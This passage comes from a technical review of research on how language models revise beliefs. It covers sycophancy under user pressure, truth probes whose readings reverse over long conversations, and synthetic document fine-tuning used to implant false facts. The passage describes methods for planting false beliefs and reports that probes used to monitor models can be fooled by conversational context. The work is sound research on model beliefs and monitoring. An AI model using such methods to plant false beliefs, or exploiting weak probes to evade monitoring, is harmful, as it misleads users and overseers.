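where p is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related ones. The second factor is a geometric mean, which penalizes gaps heavily. A model that always gets the main question right but gets three related ones right 90%, 90% and 10% of the time scores 0.43, although its ordinary average on the related questions is 0.63.

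Xu and colleagues then took questions with perfect self-consistency and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percent, when the prompt includes one interfering item from other speakers.

| Model | High neighbour consistency | Low neighbour consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
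| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

The low-scoring answers were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to fail. The score therefore improves on self-consistency, which was the same for both groups and so couldn't have predicted the difference. But the score leaves much unexplained, since more than a tenth of the high-scoring answers also failed. For the most extreme 5% of questions in Qwen3-30B, the gap was much larger (12.3 against 51.0), though each group had only 36 questions. In the reasoning version, it was just 13.1 against 17.0.

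In some versions of the interference, the other speakers gave the wrong answer or made only true statements about the wrong person, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer was Newton. In others, a document attributed to a friend, a blog or an academic paper made the false claim. When every other speaker gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 81% on high-scoring questions and 62% on low-scoring ones. A single speaker with the right answer markedly improved both. Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually helped, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes made things worse.

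A model that stops answering "Newton" after reading true remarks about Leibniz has plainly made a mistake, because those remarks are no reason to change the answer. It's less clear that a model should ignore an academic paper or several speakers who agree. Xu and colleagues count every change away from the right answer as a failure, so their test measures how well a belief resists misleading text. A model that never changed its answer would do best. They also taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had not known, training it to give the same answers whatever the context. Its accuracy under interference was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They acknowledge that the same technique could protect a false belief from correction.

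### Evidence and pushback

A tester has to vary evidence and pressure separately to tell which one the model is responding to. Guo and Cui wrote four versions of each scenario: with evidence only, with pressure only, with both and with neither. The pressure comes from someone with a stake in the decision, who urges a conclusion without adding any relevant fact. They calculated the effect of evidence by averaging the change from adding it when pressure was present and the change from adding it when pressure was absent, and they calculated the effect of pressure the same way.

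Qwen3-8B's choices about what was true moved by 0.35 with evidence and 0.12 with pressure, which looks fairly sensible. Its recommendations about what to do moved by −0.04 with evidence and 0.18 with pressure, so they mostly followed the pressure.

The measured effect of pressure also depends on the control text. Pressure seemed to have no effect on Qwen's recommendations (−0.04) when compared with a control in which the interested person took no side but encouraged the model to judge by the evidence. The effect was 0.26 when compared with a control in which the same person gave no advice on how to decide. When Guo and Cui told models to resist pressure, Gemma's answers moved less in the direction of the pressure on average but changed more in total, because some now moved the opposite way. An average near zero can therefore hide strong reactions against what people want. The models were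 small, and many of the estimates have wide margins of error.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested larger models by keeping the claim the same and changing who made it. The researchers added a statement favouring a plausible wrong option to exam questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could answer. The models followed the statement more often when it came from the user than from an unspecified third party, and most often, by a wide margin, when it came from an expert or a reference work. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. This looks more like a response to apparent evidence than an attempt to please the user.

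In a further comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and on these the added statement favoured the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rate rose by only 6 points for Opus 5, to 27%, and by 20 points for Sonnet 5, to 98%. Opus 5 looks much better on user pushback alone, but it mostly resisted the suggestion whichever source it came from. This isn't necessarily irrational, since a model may have grounds to doubt a source that it can't check.

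Telling the models not to defer to users also made them less likely to follow reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models). In two small open models, the researchers found 1,000 weights that supported deference to users and set them to zero. This reduced deference but also made the models less likely to accept correct information from credible sources, while their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Anyone who trains a model to withstand pushback should therefore repeat the evidence test after training. *Pressure, What Pressure?* uses three levels of pressure and requires the model to respond to evidence at every level, which also catches a model that responds to evidence only when there is no pressure.

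### Compliance and the weights

A model can give the right new probability without revising its belief. A prompt that supplies a report and asks for a probability resembles an exercise, so the model may infer what would follow from the report while still treating 350°F as the better temperature. A question that depends on the claim but doesn't mention it, such as how long the cake will need in the oven, gives the model less reason to treat the report as the premise of an exercise. Checking whether the activations change along with the answer requires a separate measurement.

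*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* includes a test of whether models deliberately flatter the user. The researchers told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. In both conditions, they also said that only factual correctness counted. The user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both, even though a separate check confirmed that the models understood the difference and could act on it. This makes deliberate flattery less likely, but a model that had learned in training to go along with users might do so out of habit, even when the user wouldn't see the answer.

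An evidence test also doesn't show how easily fine-tuning would change the belief, as the two-weight networks illustrated. A model that keeps a belief despite every report in the prompt, or despite an opponent's arguments in a debate over an implanted fact, might still lose it after a little training.

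## Following internal representations as a conversation proceeds

When a model's answers change during a conversation, its activations may still group the original claim with true statements, or they may change along with the answers. To find out which, a tester can train a probe once and apply it unchanged after each of the model's replies.

### One probe, applied after every turn

Suppose a user insists for six turns that cakes bake at 450°F, and the model gradually goes along with it. After each turn, the tester makes two copies of the conversation and adds a question such as "Do most cakes bake at 350°F?" to both. The tester fills in the answer "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other, and the probe reads the activations at the answer word. Filling in both answers shows how the model represents each one, including the one it wouldn't have given. Using copies keeps the test questions out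 of the original conversation.

The tester also needs generic questions that the conversation gives no reason to answer differently, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If the probe starts getting these wrong too, it may not work in long conversations, and its scores for the cake questions mean little. "Yes" should be the right answer to about half the questions in each set. Otherwise, a probe that detects the word "Yes" could be mistaken for one that detects truth.

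In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) summarize the scores for a set of questions with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability (w·x + b for a logistic probe), a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, a⁻ is the incorrect one, and the sum is over all questions in the set. A negative margin means the incorrect answers score higher overall. The table shows the calculation for two cake questions with invented scores. Turn 0 is before the conversation starts.

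| Question (correct answer) | Turn 0: correct, incorrect | Difference | Turn 6: correct, incorrect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do most cakes bake at 350°F? (yes) | 3, −2 | 5 | −3, 1 | −4 |
| Do most cakes bake at 450°F? (no) | 2, −1 | 3 | −1, −2 | 1 |
| Margin | | 8 | | −3 |

At turn 6, both answers to the second question have negative scores, so the probe would classify both as false. The margin doesn't reflect this, because anything that shifts both scores equally (including the constant b) cancels in the subtraction. The margin can also be negative when some questions haven't flipped, as here, so it helps to report how many have flipped. Because the margin is a sum, a tester comparing sets of different sizes should divide it by the number of questions.

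### Opposite day, consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They first trained a logistic probe on generic questions with no conversation before them. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, and showed it two example questions with wrong answers. The gap between the probe's scores for correct and incorrect answers shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The gap in scores from a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

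This first probe may have learned to detect the answer that the prompt calls for, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, still labelling the answers by their truth, and refitted the probe. The new probe had to score "No, sound can't travel through a vacuum" as factual whether or not the prompt asked for opposites.

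They then replayed two prewritten conversations, giving Gemma the assistant's lines as though it had written them. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a different model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, written by a language model for the experiment, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the refitted probe's margin became negative for questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. The accuracy of Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern.

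| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", were meant to be generic, but a conversation in which the model calls itself a god bears on them, so a tester has to choose control questions with the particular conversation in mind. Lampinen and colleagues also chose the probe's layer partly by how well it classified generic questions within these same conversations, which would make the generic margin look more stable. This probably doesn't explain the main result, since topic questions still did worse than generic ones at the other layers where the probe worked.

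When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, the probe's scores changed in much the same way, so the reversal didn't depend on Gemma reading another model's words. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with, so there was no reliable baseline for the conversation tests. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels, was no more resistant to the change. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance on the topic questions, and sometimes on generic questions too.

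Stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues had the user ask for a science-fiction story and the assistant write one. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the scores for questions about it, and a story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious changed them only somewhat. This may be because the stories were explicitly fictional, but they also differ from the conversations in other ways. For example, the assistant tells a story in one reply but speaks for itself over many turns in the conversations.

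In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores for the consciousness questions swung with each message, depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues also extended the chakras conversation. In the added exchange, the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the assistant criticizes its earlier replies. This moved the margin for the chakra questions back towards the correct answers, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, it also reduced the margin for generic questions, even though the model's answers to them hardly changed and 94.8% were still correct.

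The effect of steering also depended on the preceding conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". Pushing along it in an empty prompt made Gemma say "Yes" more often to both the consciousness and the chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely. So a tester can't assume that a steering direction will keep its effect throughout a conversation, even after checking it in another long conversation.

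### A change of belief, a role or a different meaning

The simplest explanation is that Gemma came to believe what the conversations claimed. Its answers and activations changed together, and the refitted probe had already held up when Gemma was told to give false answers. But the swings during the argument count against a settled change of mind, because Gemma's beliefs would have had to change with every message. The conversations also offered mostly assertions and no good evidence that chakras have spiritual power, so even if Gemma's belief did change, that would not show it can revise a belief for a good reason.

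Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role. This fits the argument, the partial recovery when the assistant becomes a critic, and the similar results from replayed and live conversations. It also fits the weak effect of the stories, which cast the model only as a narrator. But role-play doesn't always reverse a truth probe's scores. When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted models to speak as historical figures, the characters were convincing but the scores hardly changed. The two studies used different probes, models and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but role-play alone doesn't explain why one role changes the scores and another doesn't.

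In these conversations, the probe's direction may instead track how well an answer fits what the current speaker has been saying, rather than whether it is true. A true statement about sound fits a conversation about chakras as well as it fits any other conversation, so the generic scores would hold while the chakra scores reversed. The probe can't have become useless, because it still sorted generic facts correctly at the same point in the same conversation. Nor can it simply track the answer that an opposite-day prompt calls for, because the refitting penalized that. But training on one kind of inverted prompt would not necessarily stop the probe from tracking fit with the speaker, since it could learn to handle opposite day as a special case.

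This last explanation overlaps with role-play. If the direction tracks what the current speaker would maintain, the score depends on the speaker's role, and the probe never measured truth alone. None of the controls separates the two explanations. A useful next test would be to train a single probe on activations collected after several conversations on different topics, with both the generic and the topic answers labeled by their truth, and then test it on a held-out conversation. If the probe succeeded, the model would still be separating true answers from false ones, and the original probe would have been using the wrong direction. Failure would be less conclusive, as it is for any probe.

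It's also unclear whether the model uses what the main probe reads. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after filling in the answer, so those activations can't have produced it, and the steering test used a different direction at an earlier token. They add that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. Whatever the explanation, a probe that works well in short prompts may classify a false claim as true later in a conversation about that claim, which is a problem for anyone using the probe to monitor a model.

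### Reading a whole distribution

Nobody can calculate how much a remark about chakras should change a model's credence, so it's hard to judge whether the changes in Gemma are the right size. With artificial data, a tester can calculate the right belief after every token and look for it in the activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

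One of their examples is a source that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know where the source is in its cycle. Her belief state consists of three probabilities, one each for the fixed 0, the fixed 1 and the random digit coming next. The source is a hidden Markov model, which means that it moves between states that the observer can't see, and prints a token at each step with probabilities that depend on its state. If η lists the observer's probabilities and she sees token x, Bayes' rule gives

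η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source prints x and moves from one state to another. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in ηT⁽ˣ⁾. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. This rules out the state that prints the fixed 0. The probability that the source was in the fixed-1 state and printed a 1 is 1/3, and in that case a random digit comes next. The probability that it was in the random state and printed a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and in that case the fixed 0 comes next. Dividing each by their total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the next digit is random and 1/3 that it is the fixed 0.

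| Digits seen so far | Belief (fixed 0, fixed 1, random) | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance of a 0 after that, if the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

In all three rows, the observer gives the next digit an even chance of being 0, but the same new digit changes her beliefs differently in each. Reading only her next prediction misses this difference, as it does with the newcomer and the veteran tossing coins, but reading all three probabilities would capture it.

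Shai and colleagues trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) on tokens from sources like this, then fitted a linear regression from the activations to the ideal observer's belief state. For a source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The regression found a plane within the model's 64-number activations where nearly the same pattern appeared. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting, the pattern collapsed towards the middle of the triangle, so the regression alone hadn't produced it.

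Another source had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the transformer's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that didn't yet affect its next-token prediction. The full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from every layer, so a tester who probed one layer at a time could have missed it.

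Finding the right belief state after each token doesn't show how the transformer computes it, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer carries out Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) partly explains the computation in small transformers trained on the three-state source. Their attention adds up vectors for the past tokens, each pointing towards a corner of the triangle, and gives less weight to tokens further back.

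### A source that switches partway through

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) looked for similar structure in Llama 3.2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it a long list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution with a given mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread). Llama has a separate token for each of these numbers, so its next-token probabilities directly give its predicted distribution. After about 100 numbers, the predicted distribution closely matched the true one.

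The activations formed a smooth curve as the mean of the source went from 300 to 700, and another as its standard deviation went from 20 to 200. Because the curves bend, no single direction in the activations represents the mean throughout. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked on nearby means but got worse further along the curve. A set of probes, one for each mean, classified the activations with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. When Sarfati and colleagues steered the activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700, Llama's output at a mean of 500 was far too spread out, but steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

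In one experiment designed to show a belief changing, the first 1,000 numbers came from a distribution with mean 300 and the rest from one with mean 700, both with standard deviation 100. After the switch, the mean of Llama's predictions quickly moved to 700. The standard deviation of its predictions first rose, as though the model had become less certain about the source, and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The activations moved from one region to another over the same period.

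Sarfati and colleagues compared this with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one unchanging normal distribution. That observer averages everything she has seen. After 300 numbers from the new source, her mean would be

(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 ≈ 392,

and her standard deviation would be about 196. Llama had settled on the new source by then. This doesn't make Llama's updating irrational, since an observer who expected the source to change now and then would also move quickly. But a tester who read Llama's belief perfectly and assumed the wrong update rule would have made a very poor forecast.

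When the source alternated between the two means every 1,000 numbers, Llama adapted faster at later switches and took a more direct path between the two regions. Sarfati and colleagues describe this as early evidence that Llama was learning how the source switches. Its predictions could have the same mean and spread just before an early switch and just before a late one, yet the new numbers would shift them at different speeds.

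So the mean and spread are not enough to predict the next change, even though they fully describe Llama's prediction for the next number. They leave out the model's uncertainty about the mean, which matters here as it did for the two coins, and the probability it assigns to a switch. Llama's activations may contain this information, but these probes tested only for the source's mean and spread.

### Forecasting the next update

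For the source that prints 0, 1 and a random digit, the three probabilities are enough to predict how the model's belief will change with the next digit. A tester who reads (1/2, 1/2, 0) from a model that follows Bayes' rule can work out its belief after a 0 or a 1 before showing it either digit. The tester doesn't need to know the earlier digits, because they matter only through the current belief. The prediction works only if the tester knows how the source moves between states and the model updates roughly as the rule prescribes.

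In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how closely ordinary language models meet these conditions. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. The language models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the ideal observer's belief state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). For two of the four families of hidden Markov models, the belief state could be recovered linearly more accurately from the activations than from the correct next-letter probabilities.

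Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state in the activations for the last ten letters with a different one. The models' predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, a belief state includes the next-letter prediction, and that part alone could account for the shift. Balcells and colleagues say it is still unresolved whether the rest of the belief state affects the model's later predictions. The three rows in the table of digits differ in the rest of the belief state, so a forecast of revision depends on it. The models' outputs were also less accurate than the probe results might suggest. Qwen3.5 9B typically predicted about as well as a program that looked back only three to five letters.

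The evidence is weaker for text that looks like ordinary English. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, but sometimes moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small model on the documents and used a probe to recover the ideal observer's probabilities for the eight directions, with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text where the direction jumped at random, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore came from recognising the current direction in the text. At most a small part came from information about how the direction changes, which a forecast needs.

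There is no known update rule for ordinary stories. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story on emotions such as happiness, sadness and fear. Probes given only the activations from the story predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings changed sensibly, with happiness dropping when the hero fell into a hole and rising again after a rescue. But the probes read each rating after the model had processed the sentence. Bigelow and colleagues note that the changes themselves are difficult to model because the amount of evidence varies enormously between texts.

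The same difficulty applies to a claim about cakes. A tester could probe the model before and after reports of known strength in many conversations, try to fit an update rule to the changes, and use it to forecast the changes in new conversations. The activations would add useful information only if this forecast were more accurate than one based on the model's stated credence and the strength of the report.

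## Fine-tuning the model on a contrary claim

Presenting evidence in a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. To test whether training would change a belief, a tester can copy the model, fine-tune the copy on text that contradicts the belief, and ask both models the same questions.

### From a claim to 40,000 documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) starts with choosing the claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims in four classes, ordered from easiest to hardest for a model to accept.

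| Class | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
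| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance | Basic science |

A model can accept the claim about Indonesia without giving up an earlier belief, so a tester studying revision also needs claims from the other classes. The tester should also question the model before fine-tuning it. Slocum and colleagues made their after-cutoff claims by denying surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the model often favored the false version even before fine-tuning.

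The next step is to write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including details that the claim itself leaves open. For instance, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same, and the documents need to agree on which.

A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises them to match the description. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per fact, at about 500 tokens each. The 20 million tokens for each fact cost about $80 with a small commercial model.

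Training on these documents alone makes a model bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. A model that has learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio may mention it when someone asks about careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in 40,000 ordinary web pages and by putting the same short tag in front of every synthetic document, without training the model to produce the tag. The model could then learn to raise the subject when it saw the tag, and still absorb what the documents claimed.

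They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually training a separate copy of the model for each fact. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights.

In runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, the false belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. Further documents made the most difference for the egregious facts. A tester could use the number of documents needed to instill the false belief as a rough measure of how entrenched the original belief is, as long as the documents for each claim were equally good.

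The variety of the training documents also matters. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, a model trained only on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on many different kinds of document, but it did much worse when it had to reason from the fact. Testing with direct questions alone would have missed this difference.

### Prompts and direct edits for comparison

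To see what training adds, Slocum and colleagues also tried two methods that take less compute. One was prompting, for which they had a Claude model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) for each fact and kept the most effective one.

The direct edits used AlphaEdit, which treats part of the weights as a store that links subjects to objects. It calculates a change to the weights that would, for example, link the best temperature for baking cakes to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit handles only one short fact at a time, so each description was split into single sentences, with a separate edit for each.

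AlphaEdit did poorly on almost every test. It often implanted one aspect of the story without the rest. A short sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but in a longer sentence the activations that AlphaEdit takes to represent the subject also carry information about the surrounding words. Adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably help. These results are evidence against using AlphaEdit to implant a whole story, but it may do better at changing an isolated fact, which is what it was designed for.

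### Using the fact and defending it

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how much an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge, and they measure it in three ways. The first, generality, is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. Besides the bakery budget, they asked the cake model for smart-oven code and safety rules for a commercial kitchen. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one.

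Prompted and SDF models both did well, though both used egregious facts less often in practical tasks. SDF models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every training document was in English. The judge skipped ambiguous responses when scoring, so a model that hedged half the time and otherwise followed the false claim would score 100%.

The second measure is robustness. The researchers told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns. SDF facts mostly survived these tests better than prompted ones, though the models gave up some of the egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a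 text.

One implanted claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, although they had rejected it. When the models were told to say what they really believed, the prompted model answered that the amendment had been defeated, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In the debate, the SDF model defended its account to the end, but the prompted model conceded that its story was "problematic".

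But the arguments in that debate were weak. The opponent kept insisting that such a narrow margin couldn't have changed the law at once, but a narrow majority is still a majority. Someone who really believed the amendment had passed would have had little reason to change their mind. So the debate tests resistance to pressure more than response to evidence.

Documents had a much larger effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned an account of what had really happened, belief in the SDF facts dropped substantially. But for most classes of fact, a search result supporting the false claim shifted the untrained model's beliefs by a similar amount. A contradicting document therefore seems to change belief in SDF facts about as easily as it changes ordinary knowledge.

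Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while questioning its own knowledge. The model switched positions partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one response about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they already believe.

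The researchers also tested whether an SDF model was only pretending to believe what it had been taught. They told a model without SDF training to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on ordinary questions but much worse when told to scrutinize its answers. It was also quicker than the SDF model to abandon subtle claims and claims about events before its training cutoff in scenarios where a false answer would have done harm. A pretending model is a useful control because any test it passes can't distinguish pretence from belief.

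### Why two probes disagree

For the third measure, internal representation, Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe. They trained it on the edited model's activations at layer 35, using 200 true and false answers to questions about topics such as companies, artists and plants, none of which involved the implanted fact. They then applied the probe to answers about the implanted fact and counted the implant as successful only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false.

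Both prompted and SDF facts passed this probe in most cases, though some of the most egregious ones failed. By itself, the probe barely distinguishes a model given the 450°F claim in a prompt from one trained on it. Yet the prompted facts were the ones that models abandoned when challenged.

Part of the disagreement comes from what was in the prompt when the researchers applied the probe. When they added the instruction to doubt and applied the probe again, scores for prompted facts fell more than scores for SDF facts. The activations could show that the prompted belief was weak, but only after the model had been challenged, which made the reading part of a dynamic test.

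A standard probe also isn't trained to pick up features that distinguish implanted facts, because its training set contains no implanted facts. An adversarial probe is trained on implanted facts as well, labelled by whether they are actually true. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, then added 20 facts they had not implanted to the probe's dataset. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact.

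Suppose each activation has two numbers. Ordinary and implanted truths are at (1, 0), ordinary falsehoods are at (−1, 0), and implanted falsehoods are at (1, 1). A standard probe with direction (1, 0) gives implanted falsehoods a score of 1, the same as truths. An adversarial probe can learn the direction (1, −2), which gives both kinds of falsehood a score of −1 and truths a score of 1.

The table shows how SDF facts in each class did on the different tests.

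| Class | Under challenge | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Mostly kept | Scored as true | Missed all of them |
| Before the cutoff | Mostly kept | Scored as true | Missed three of five |
| Subtle | Mostly kept | Scored as true | Detected |
| Egregious | Some given up | Scored as true, with exceptions | Detected |

The subtle facts are the hardest to interpret because the model's outputs still support them when challenged and the standard probe classifies them as true, but their activations still differ in some way from those of other facts.

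The adversarial probe may be detecting something other than disbelief. In the two-number example, the second number might reflect the model's doubt about the claim, or only an unusual mix of words in the documents the claim came from, and the probe would work equally well in both cases. Implanted true facts are included in the probe's training to keep it from relying on such traces, because a probe that only detected synthetic text would get those facts wrong. When Slocum and colleagues left them out, the probe caught more of the before-cutoff facts, so SDF does leave traces unrelated to truth.

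The control may not remove every such trace. To see what an adversarial probe had learned, the researchers broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into more interpretable features. Some features respond to false statements and conspiracy theories, which looks like disbelief, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a trained model often named the implanted fact. So the probe may have detected facts that the model had learned as surprising but true.

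A fact that the adversarial probe doesn't detect may not be a full belief either, because the probe tested only for a linear direction at one layer. The probe was also applied to an 8-billion-parameter model with 40 implanted facts, while the debates used a 70-billion-parameter model with one, so differences between the models could explain some of the disagreement between the tests. To compare a probe with behaviour, a tester should measure both on the same copy of the model.

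### Carrying a probe over or refitting it

Fine-tuning a model on one claim may change how it represents truth in general, as well as how it represents that claim. The tester must therefore choose between reusing a probe trained on the original model and training a new one on the fine-tuned model, and either choice can go wrong.

Suppose that before training, truths are at (1, 0) and falsehoods, including the 450°F claim, are at (−1, 0). Training moves all truths to (0, 1) and all falsehoods, still including the claim, to (0, −1). The old probe, with direction (1, 0), now scores every statement 0. The claim's score has therefore risen from −1 to 0, which could be mistaken for a partial change of belief. A new probe, fitted to ordinary facts in the trained copy, correctly scores the claim −1.

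Refitting the probe can hide a real change, though. If training made the model treat every true statement as false and vice versa, a new probe trained on the correct labels would reverse its direction, and its scores would look normal. The old probe would show the reversal. The tester should use both, and check that the old probe still classifies ordinary facts correctly in the trained copy. Slocum and colleagues fitted their standard probe to the edited model, so an outdated direction can't explain why it scored the implanted facts as true.

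Sutradhar and Roger compared the two approaches on Qwen3 8B, including the version they had trained to believe false facts placed in a tag in the prompt. They used a Jacobian lens rather than a truth probe. The lens estimates how the activations at a middle layer will affect the final layer and lists the words those activations make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count just after the model had read a fact, using a lens fitted to the original model.

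| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| SDF, reading the fact it was trained on | 0.006 | |
| SDF, reading another model's false fact | 0.324 | |
| Trained to believe tagged facts | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The low counts could mean that the trained models no longer treated the facts as false, or that the old lens no longer worked on them. So Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model. The results hardly changed, and the counts for false and true tagged facts never differed by more than 0.004, so an outdated lens probably doesn't explain the low counts.

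But some of the drop had nothing to do with believing a particular fact. Sutradhar and Roger also put familiar falsehoods in the prompt without the tag. The models weren't supposed to believe these, but training on tagged facts still reduced the count of signs of falsity from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34.

Ordinary SDF had a similar side effect. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things the researchers had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave these things an average probability of 0.008 of being real, while models trained by SDF on a single false fact gave 0.343. A model may accept the target claim because it has become more credulous in general, so tests of an implant should include invented names like these.

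To check the lens against behaviour, they gave each model 80 false facts and challenged it twice in each conversation, first saying that reliable sources disagreed and then that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model still held the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained on tagged facts and 55% for the version further trained not to cite the prompt. Across the three models, a lower count went with firmer belief.

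The lens was much less informative within a single model. In the model trained on tagged facts, the count of signs of falsity had almost no correlation with how often each fact survived (0.03). In the version trained not to cite the prompt, the correlation was −0.37, so facts with more signs of falsity tended to survive less often. A tester could reasonably use the lens to compare these models, but not to predict which of the first model's facts would last. The lens's overall reading of that model suggested belief, yet the model gave up its facts in about half of the conversations.

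### When the old belief survives training

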